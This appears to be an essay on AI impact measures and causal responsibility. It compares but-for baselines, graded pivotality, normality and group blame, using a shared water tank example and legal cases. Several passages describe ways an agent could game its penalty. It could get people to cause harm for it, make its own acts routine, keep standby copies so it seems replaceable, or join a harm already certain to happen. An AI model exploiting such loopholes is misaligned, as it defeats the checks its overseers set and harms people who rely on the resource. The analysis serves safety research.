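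Researchers have also applied the idea to language models that use tools or work together. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the concern about unrequested changes to relative reachability. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favors that risked harming an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the share of risky favors that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors (70.5% instead of 77.5%). The penalty targets one known kind of harm, so it is narrower than a general impact measure.

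### One tank, two contributors

Suppose an AI agent and a person each release a chemical into a shared water tank, and the water becomes unusable. In one version, each chemical is harmless alone, but the two react and spoil the water. In the other, either chemical alone would have spoiled it. We scale the penalty so that losing the water counts as 1.

The stepwise baseline removes the agent's release and leaves the person's in place. If the water needed both chemicals to spoil, it would have stayed usable, so the agent's penalty is 1. If either was enough, the water would have spoiled anyway, so the penalty is 0. The penalty therefore follows the but-for test. The early papers put everyone else's actions into the baseline to keep agents from interfering with things like another person's sushi. That choice brought in the but-for test, although adopting a theory of causation was not the goal.

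The table compares the agent's penalty with the two human-based formulas from earlier sections. It also shows what the agent should expect if it must choose before knowing what the person will do, given a 0.9 chance that the person releases the chemical.

| Measure for the AI agent | Both chemicals needed | Either chemical enough |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1) | 1 | 1/2 |
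| Expected baseline penalty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected 1/(N + 1) | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Necessity-sufficiency strength (normality 0.1 for the AI's act, 0.9 for the person's) | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The expected penalty is the chance that the agent's release will make the difference. When both chemicals are needed, the release makes the difference if the person acts, and when either is enough, it does so if the person doesn't. If the release earns a task reward of 0.5 and β is 1, the agent holds back when both chemicals are needed and goes ahead when either is enough.

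The fourth row shows Halpern's degree of blame. When either chemical is enough to spoil the water, the agent has a 0.9 chance of sharing an overdetermined outcome, which counts as 1/2, and a 0.1 chance of spoiling the water alone, which counts as 1. The expected value is 0.55, so uncertainty does little to close the gap between the two approaches.

In the last column, the expected penalty and the causal strength are both 0.1 by coincidence. The penalty is 0.1 because the person will probably act, whereas the strength is 0.1 because the AI's act is abnormal. If the AI's release became more routine, with a normality of 0.5, the strength would rise to 0.5 and the penalty would stay at 0.1.

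The expected penalty also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of the person acting at 0.99 calculates an expected penalty of only 0.01 in the second version. Halpern raises the same issue about a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for some patients, and notes that legal arguments may depend on what the doctor should have known.

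*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) builds such a standard into its account. Its basic measure of blame is how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference action. In the tank example, this gives 0.9 and 0.1, as the expected penalty does. But the paper departs from this measure when an AI wrongly decides a case without flagging it for a human who would have made the same mistake. It still holds the AI responsible, along with whoever designed the flagging mechanism, because the AI should have considered that a human might help.

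### How firm is the zero?

Whether an overdetermined outcome gets a penalty of zero depends on several modeling choices, and the first is how much detail the measure uses to describe the outcome. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a blog post about penalties that make an agent try to control everyone around it, proposes comparing individual effects with and without the agent's action. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth anyway, an agent that causes a similar disaster avoids the penalty only if its disaster affects the same objects in the same way at the same moment. By that standard, an agent whose chemical left a different residue in the tank would incur a penalty.

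The penalty also depends on when the person acts. Suppose either chemical is enough to spoil the tank, and the person releases theirs ten steps after the AI does. The AI's release preempts the person's, and people normally treat a preempting act as the cause. Krakovna and colleagues' version compares the futures with and without the AI's release at every later step, using a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight. The futures differ only for the ten steps in which the water would still have been usable, so the penalty is 1 − γ¹⁰, or about 0.1 if γ is 0.99. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compare the futures at a single later step. If the person has acted by then, the tank is spoiled in both futures and the penalty is zero.

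Holding the person fixed is also ambiguous if the person reacts to the agent. Suppose the person released the second chemical only because the agent had released the first. If we remove the agent's release and let the person respond, neither chemical enters the tank, so the agent's penalty is 1 even if either chemical alone was enough. If we keep the person's release in place, the penalty is 0. The blog post's preferred version penalizes the agent for its own effects and not for other people's decisions. Its author concedes that the agent could then avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the harm for it, and doubts that any simple rule can separate manipulation from ordinary influence.

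Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in which the backup cause is the agent's own inaction. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving normally. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define for tasks in general.

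Nayebi's baseline goes wrong in the other direction if we apply it to the tank unchanged. In his model, doing nothing leaves the world as it is, which makes sense in his one-round game, where the human can only let the agent act or switch it off. In the tank, this baseline would compare the spoiled water with the clean water from before and charge the agent 1 in both versions.

The two original measures treat rescues differently. If the person's chemical alone would spoil the water and the agent neutralizes it, relative reachability gives no penalty, because the agent has only kept options open. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the change, because the agent can now pursue goals that the spoiled water would have ruled out.

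### Taking away someone else's options

A metric from research on traffic and mobile robots asks how much one agent restricts another. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, compare the range of moves a second agent could make without a collision in two situations. In one, the first agent does what it actually did, and in the other it does what people would expect of it. The metric is

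(V expected − V actual) / V expected

where V is the size of that range, and they limit the result to between −1 and 1. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe moves, it scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot about 10% more room, and scores −0.1.

The researchers propose using the metric to judge past interactions and guide an agent's choices, so it could serve as a penalty. Its baseline is expected behavior instead of inaction. In one example, two agents meet a third head-on and move apart to let it through. The metric rates the pair as courteous to the third agent if people expected everyone to hold their course, but as restrictive if people expected everyone to yield to the left. An agent that does exactly what is expected always scores 0 for its effect on others. If releasing the chemical were the AI's normal job, it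 would therefore score 0 in both versions of the tank example, even when its release changed the outcome.

If people expected it not to release anything, the earlier pattern returns. George and colleagues show this with two agents accelerating from opposite sides towards a stationary third agent between them. The third has no safe move left, but the other two each score 0, because if either had behaved as expected, the other would still have hit the third. George and colleagues compare this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle, and say that their metric does not cover such cases, which need a measure of group responsibility.

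### Scoring the group

Several of the same researchers have since supplied a measure for groups. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) replaces all the group members' actions at once. In the tank example, the AI and the person together score 1, whether both chemicals were needed or either was enough.

Their algorithm identifies the group's members by testing individuals first, then pairs, then larger sets. It ranks contributors in tiers, with those who matter only once others have acted in lower tiers. In a simulated crossing with a robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of the pedestrians according to the individual metric and all seven according to the group method. These were grid-world simulations in which nobody adapted to anyone else, so they are weak evidence about real traffic.

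A tier identifies a contributor but doesn't determine the size of its penalty. The 2026 paper suggests dividing penalties by the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. In the tank example, the second to join adds all the damage if both chemicals are needed, and the first adds all of it if either is enough. Each contributor comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the penalty in both versions. The blog post on clinginess had also suggested that a solution might use something like the Shapley value. The calculation needs a separate scenario for every possible subset of contributors, so twenty contributors require over a million scenarios.

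*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) offers a way to divide blame among a team of robots that takes less computation. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may be harmless, but several at once can block the way for people. The method computes a penalty for the whole team and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced the penalty by itself. In the tank, the AI and the person could have reduced it equally, so each again gets 1/2 in both versions. However, the method assumes robots that do little or no harm alone, so it was not meant for the second version.

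The formula adds a constant to each party's score to keep the results in range, so the shares are not strictly proportional to what each could have prevented. Suppose the damage requires both chemicals, and the person could not have held theirs back. The AI's share is only 2/3, even though the AI could have prevented all the damage and the person none of it.

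## Should an impact measure match human judgments or correct them?

Several authors have addressed related questions. Woodward argues that people mostly choose causes in ways that serve sensible goals, but sometimes choose the wrong cause given those goals, and that thinking about the goals can suggest reforms. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, show how a definition of cause can include norms, but leave open which norms it should include. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin want to judge an AI by the standards a trustworthy system should meet, even when the AI could not have changed the outcome. Carro and Lagnado, who measured how people judge an AI that hacks a bank, call their approach descriptive, not normative, though they think their findings can inform liability rules. None of these works is about impact measures, so arguments for matching or correcting human judgments must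 rely on evidence collected for other purposes.

### The case for matching

An impact measure is meant to keep an agent from doing things people would object to. When several contributors cause a harm, how much people object to each one depends partly on how responsible they think it was. The simplest argument for matching human judgments is that the penalty should therefore be larger the more responsible people think the agent was.

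But people make several different judgments about the same act. When a user told the AI to hack the bank, Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI an average of 62.2 for causing the losses, 51.9 for being able to foresee them and 47.4 for blame. A designer would have to choose among these ratings, and none of them determines how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid the harm. It is more plausible that the penalty should match only the order of people's ratings, so that it is larger where people would hold the agent more responsible. Even this conflicts with a but-for penalty, which treats an agent that helped to overdetermine a harm the same as one that had no part in it.

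Matching human judgments is most useful in cases of overdetermination. Suppose two AI agents share a water tank, and each can release a chemical that would be enough to spoil it. An agent gets a task reward of 0.4 for releasing its chemical, and the full penalty for losing the water is 1. The table shows what an agent gains by releasing its chemical instead of holding back.

| Penalty | If the other agent holds back | If the other agent releases |
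|---|---|---|
| But-for | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 1/(N + 1) | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Under the but-for penalty, an agent that expects the other to release its chemical does better by releasing its own. Both may therefore release their chemicals, and neither is penalized for spoiling the water. Graded pivotality penalizes each of them by one half, which is more than the reward, so each holds back regardless of what it expects the other to do.

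This doesn't always work. If the reward were 0.6, both agents could release the chemical under either penalty. If the other contributor is a person who will release the chemical regardless, the agent gives up its reward without saving the water. Assigning some responsibility in overdetermined cases is therefore useful mainly when the other contributors face the same penalty. A designer who controls both agents could also prevent the loss by planning their actions together, because their combined reward of 0.8 is less than the loss.

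People's judgments may also carry useful information, since they often pick out good targets for intervention. But the better this explanation is, the less a designer needs the judgments, because a measure could calculate the best target from a causal model and avoid mistakes such as naming the infection when malnutrition matters more. A defender of matching can reply that designers rarely have a complete model, and that people's judgments may reflect unwritten background knowledge. That is a good reason to consult the judgments when testing a measure, but a weaker reason to copy them into the measure.

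Finally, people must be able to understand a score and contest it. If an AI pours enough poison into a water tank to ruin it and scores zero because someone else did the same, that is a poor explanation to give the people who relied on the water. However, a formula that predicts people's ratings can be hard to explain. The but-for test can be explained in one sentence, but few people could check a weighted sum with weights fitted to other people's ratings. The formula 1/(N + 1) is a reasonable compromise, because anyone can count the changes and argue about what should count as a change.

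### A legal precedent

American courts have also disagreed about whether a causal test matches ordinary judgment. Federal law sets a 20-year minimum sentence for distributing certain drugs when death or serious injury "results from" their use. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court heard the case of Burrage, who had sold heroin to a user who died after taking several drugs. The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause of death. The jury convicted Burrage, the judge sentenced him to 20 years, and an appeals court upheld the instruction.

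The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and held that the longer sentence required but-for causation. Because the statute doesn't define "results from", the Court gave the phrase its ordinary meaning, and it called policy concerns "beside the point".

The ruling leaves overdetermined cases open, because it applies "at least" where the drug was not an independently sufficient cause of the death. If two dealers had each sold the victim a lethal dose, both could avoid the longer sentence under a strict but-for rule, much as neither of the two AI agents incurs a but-for penalty.

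Macleod tested the Court's view of ordinary meaning in a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. The survey covered the drug statute, employment discrimination law, the federal hate crimes law and similar jury instructions. According to Marcia McCormick's 2019 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, each participant read a short story modeled on a case in which the Court had required but-for causation. In one story, an employer fires someone when age and one other reason could have led to the decision, and participants said whether the firing was "because of" age. Macleod randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, in which the improper reason was necessary and sufficient for the result, only necessary, only sufficient, or neither.

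A sizeable majority of participants found causation even when the improper reason was neither necessary nor sufficient. Sufficiency affected their answers much more than necessity did, and their moral preferences also followed sufficiency. Macleod concludes that most people read the statutes as requiring a "substantial factor", a standard the Court has rejected.

These results support charging an AI for its part in an overdetermined harm. They also fit graded pivotality where a contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient. If all three reasons were present and any two would have been enough, graded pivotality gives each 1/2. But participants judged only whether the improper reason was a cause, so the survey doesn't show whether a designer should charge one half or some other amount. Participants in the minority were also as confident as the majority that their reading was the only right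 one, so any standard would probably seem obviously wrong to some people.

Small changes in causal wording also changed the answers. This gives some support to Justice Ginsburg's objection in *Burrage*. She agreed with the result but, according to the Federalist Society's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) summary, objected to comparing "results from" with similar wording in employment law.

The ruling and the survey are weak precedents for AI design. The Court has called its but-for rule "ancient", but Sperino argues that the rule became certain only in 2020 and that the Court's own cases from the past forty years disprove the claim that it is ancient. Courts care about ordinary meaning because they have to interpret words that someone else wrote. The designer of a penalty has no such words to interpret, so they need a reason to think that following ordinary judgment would make the agent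 behave well.

*The Causal Mechanism Theory of Legal Causation* offers a reason of this kind for tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. The mechanism theory requires a process that connects a cause to its effect. The article argues that this theory, already widely accepted as an account of ordinary causal claims, is the only theory of legal causation compatible with the best liability rule in a decentralized tort system. If so, following ordinary judgments in tort law also creates good incentives. The argument is hard to extend to impact measures because the theory leaves out normality, which clearly affects people's ratings, and has trouble with cases where an AI only switches off a safety device before someone else causes an accident.

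### The case for correcting

Copying people's judgments in full would bring in abnormal deflation. Suppose the person's chemical was enough to spoil the tank. Under the necessity-sufficiency measure, the AI's charge then equals the normality of its own act. If a designer bans the release and its normality falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the ban lowers the charge by the same amount. In defense of matching, people's ratings fell much less, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The designer could avoid the problem by keeping graded pivotality, leaving out normality and adding a separate penalty for breaking rules, but that amounts to correcting the judgments.

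Supersession causes a worse problem when people misuse an AI. *Graded Causation and Defaults* discusses a legal example in which Anne negligently spills gasoline. The law counts her action as a cause of the fire if Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into the gasoline, but not if he throws it maliciously. The paper's definition produces a similar pattern by treating Bob's malice as less normal than Anne's negligence, and her negligence as less normal than Bob's carelessness. Anne therefore ranks above a careless Bob as a cause, but below a malicious one.

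An impact measure that matched human judgments would penalize an AI in Anne's position less for leaving something dangerous within reach if the person who used it was malicious. A court can discount Anne's part because it can punish Bob, but the designer of an AI's penalty usually can't punish him. The AI's care also matters most when malicious people are likely to turn up, so the human pattern seems wrong for this purpose.

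Matching human judgments would also penalize an AI less than a human in the same role, since people rated the AI as less of a cause. The direction of the difference also varies among the earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review. People blamed humans less than the system in autonomous vehicles, but blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision in agriculture. In healthcare, they judged humans and AI systems about equally. A matched penalty might therefore vary by industry for the same contribution to the same harm. The best defense of matching is that people are responding to real differences in control, such as whether the AI could have refused. If so, the designer should include control in the formula directly and apply it to humans and machines alike.

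An agent could also manipulate a penalty based on normality or replaceability. Suppose both chemicals are needed to spoil the tank and the person's release has a normality of 0.5. The AI's causal strength is 0.95 if its release is rare (0.1) but 0.55 if it is routine (0.9), so the AI could lower its score by releasing the chemical more often. Replaceability is even easier to arrange for software. If a company keeps two copies on standby, each with a 0.9 probability of taking over, the chance of a replacement is 0.99.

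Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a human version of this, which the philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to them. A homeowner asks a neighbor to water some flowers, the neighbor doesn't, and the flowers die. If everybody knows the neighbor is unreliable, is the neighbor less responsible, and could people escape responsibility by becoming known for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbor would be no less culpable, but that people would see the neighbor as less of a cause and hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing badly. By the same reasoning, an unreliable AI's causal score would fall, and whoever deployed it would bear some of the responsibility.

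A designer could prevent some of this manipulation by fixing the norms in advance, so that the agent can't change them by repeating an act. A but-for penalty can also be manipulated, because an agent can wait until somebody else is certain to cause the harm and then join in without penalty, whereas 1/(N + 1) would still give it a penalty of one half. Manipulation is therefore a reason not to copy people's sensitivity to normality and replaceability, but it doesn't favor the but-for test.

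Small shares of responsibility create a different problem. Suppose a hundred AI agents each release waste into a reservoir, and any ten releases would have been enough to spoil it. For one agent to become pivotal, 90 of the others would have to hold back, so each agent's responsibility is only 1/91. A task reward of 0.4 outweighs that share, so every agent that expects the others to release their waste releases its own. The hundred shares add up to about 1.1, so the formula still accounts for the harm, but the hundred task rewards add up to 40.

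A task reward usually measures only how well an agent did what someone told it to do. If the agents' rewards instead measured benefits to people on the same scale as the harm, the reservoir might be worth sacrificing. A but-for penalty doesn't help, because it is zero for each agent. Preventing this kind of harm probably requires a limit on the agents' total releases, which no score for an individual contribution can replace.

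### Who decides what is normal?

A measure that includes normality needs someone to specify the norms, and people disagree about those. *Graded Causation and Defaults* handles this by separating norms from facts. Experiments can in principle check the causal equations, while a separate ordering ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Two people can therefore accept the same equations but use different orderings.

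The paper illustrates this with another neighbor, who doesn't water the flowers during a hot spell. Some philosophers deny that a failure to act is ever a cause, while others count every such failure as one, including those of neighbors whom nobody asked to help. A third group gives omissions a secondary status, and a fourth thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce all four positions by changing only the ordering. This would help people contesting a score see whether they disagree about what happened or about what should have happened.

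Norms also fill a gap in impact measures that compare an agent's action with inaction. A gardening robot that ignores its instructions and lets the flowers die gets no penalty, because it did nothing. People would hold the robot responsible for not doing what was expected of it. The usual reply is that the task reward should cover neglected duties, which works as long as the designer remembered to include them.

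However, the definition requires the imagined alternative to be at least as normal as what happened, and this gives some bad results for the tank. If an alternative is more normal than what happened in one respect and less normal in another, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them, and an incomparable alternative doesn't count. The table shows whether the AI's release would be a cause of the spoiled water under this requirement.

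| AI's release | Person's release | Both chemicals needed | Either chemical enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Cause | Cause |
| Abnormal | Normal | Cause | Not a cause |
| Normal | Abnormal or normal | Not a cause | Not a cause |

When either chemical is enough to spoil the water, the water stays clean only if neither the AI nor the person releases anything. If the AI's release is forbidden and the person's is normal, this alternative is more normal for the AI but less normal for the person. It therefore doesn't count when judging whether either release was a cause, so nothing in the model caused the water to spoil. If releasing the chemical is the AI's normal behavior, the AI is never a cause, even when both chemicals were needed.

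A referee raised much the same concern about normal events. Halpern and Hitchcock respond that the equations still contain every objective dependence, and that it is a mistake to expect judgments of actual causation to be equally objective. This is a fair defense of a theory about human judgment, but a penalty based only on the definition's verdicts would ignore the dependence in the equations, so the agent could spoil the water without being penalized.

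Halpern and Hitchcock think people can defend and criticize a choice of norms on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court, but they don't say who should make it. Statistics on usual behavior seem the most neutral source of norms, but once AI agents do most of a job, their own behavior determines what is usual. Confusing what is usual with what is right can also cause harm. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of schools that, less than a hundred years ago, often forced left-handed students to write with their right hands.

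A developer could write the rules instead, but it would be setting the standard for its own product and could declare risky behavior normal. Surveying the public would avoid that conflict of interest, but the designer would still have to decide how to treat minorities who confidently disagree. Specific rules that someone other than the developer sets before deployment look like the least bad choice, even if they soon need revising.

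The rules have to be specific. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm such as "don't cause problems" is useless for judging causes, because we can't tell whether someone broke it until we know what caused the problem. Telling an AI to "avoid side effects" has the same defect, but a rule about who may put which chemicals into the tank doesn't.

### One score for choosing, another for judging

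Part of the dispute may come from using one number both to guide an agent's choice beforehand and to assign responsibility afterwards. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* describes a similar ambiguity in legal language. Lawyers sometimes use "cause" for any empirical contribution to an outcome and sometimes for the contribution that matters most for assigning responsibility. The entry attributes much of the disagreement in this area to confusing the two uses.

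In American courts, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's act was both a factual cause of the harm, often by the but-for test, and a "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for liability. *Proximate Cause Explained* tests experimentally whether proximate cause is just the ordinary concept of causation. If so, the law would use ordinary judgment alongside the but-for test. But courts decide both questions after the harm, so this is only a partial precedent for an AI impact measure that evaluates actions in advance.

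Qi, Schölkopf and Jin draw a distinction closer to the one an AI designer needs. They apply their probability-based measure of blame to a whole policy of letting an AI handle some decisions, and reduce the blame if the policy saves money or time. They use separate rules to assign responsibility for particular errors. Similarly, an impact measure could give the agent an expected but-for penalty to use when choosing its actions, and people could judge the results afterwards by whatever richer standard they think fair.

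This does settle how to treat remote consequences. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults*, someone lights a match on a ship and a cask of rum catches fire. The ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. Few people would call the match a cause of his death, and the paper's definition ranks it low because so many unusual conditions had to hold. An agent deciding whether to light the match doesn't need this ranking, because the expected penalty for the death is already tiny. The death required rum nearby, other flammable material, that particular insurer and an unstable executive. If each had an independent 10% chance, the match had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the death.

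The separation no longer holds when the later judgment has consequences for the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent changes its behavior to score better, so a score given after one action guides the next. An investigation has much the same effect if it leads a company to retrain or withdraw a model. In the earlier tank example, where either chemical is enough, an agent with a task reward of 0.5 releases its chemical if it anticipates only the expected but-for penalty (0.1), but holds back if it anticipates the later attribution of responsibility (0.55).

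Human judgments may not be purely about the past either. Woodward observes that people typically reason backward from an effect when they make claims about actual causes, whereas the best rationales for causal selection are forward-looking and concern other occasions. He is still unsure how the two fit together.

Separate scores still require someone to decide whose behavior the guiding penalty should treat as fixed. In the example with two AI agents, each agent's but-for penalty treated the other's release as fixed, so both could spoil the water without being penalized. The proposal therefore resolves the dispute only where the designer cannot influence the other contributors and the later attribution never affects the agent's training or deployment; otherwise, the dispute shifts to those two conditions.

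The rules that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use for particular errors suggest another approach, which is to penalize the agent for failing to check with a human. Under these rules, an AI that passes a case to a human is not responsible if the human then makes an unavoidable error, but an AI that decides wrongly without asking is. In the tank example, an AI that released its chemical without consulting anyone would receive the same penalty whether or not the person's chemical would also have spoiled the water. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the AI's action was pivotal or on how normal the person's behavior was. But this approach requires someone to be available to answer, and an agent could avoid every penalty by asking about everything.
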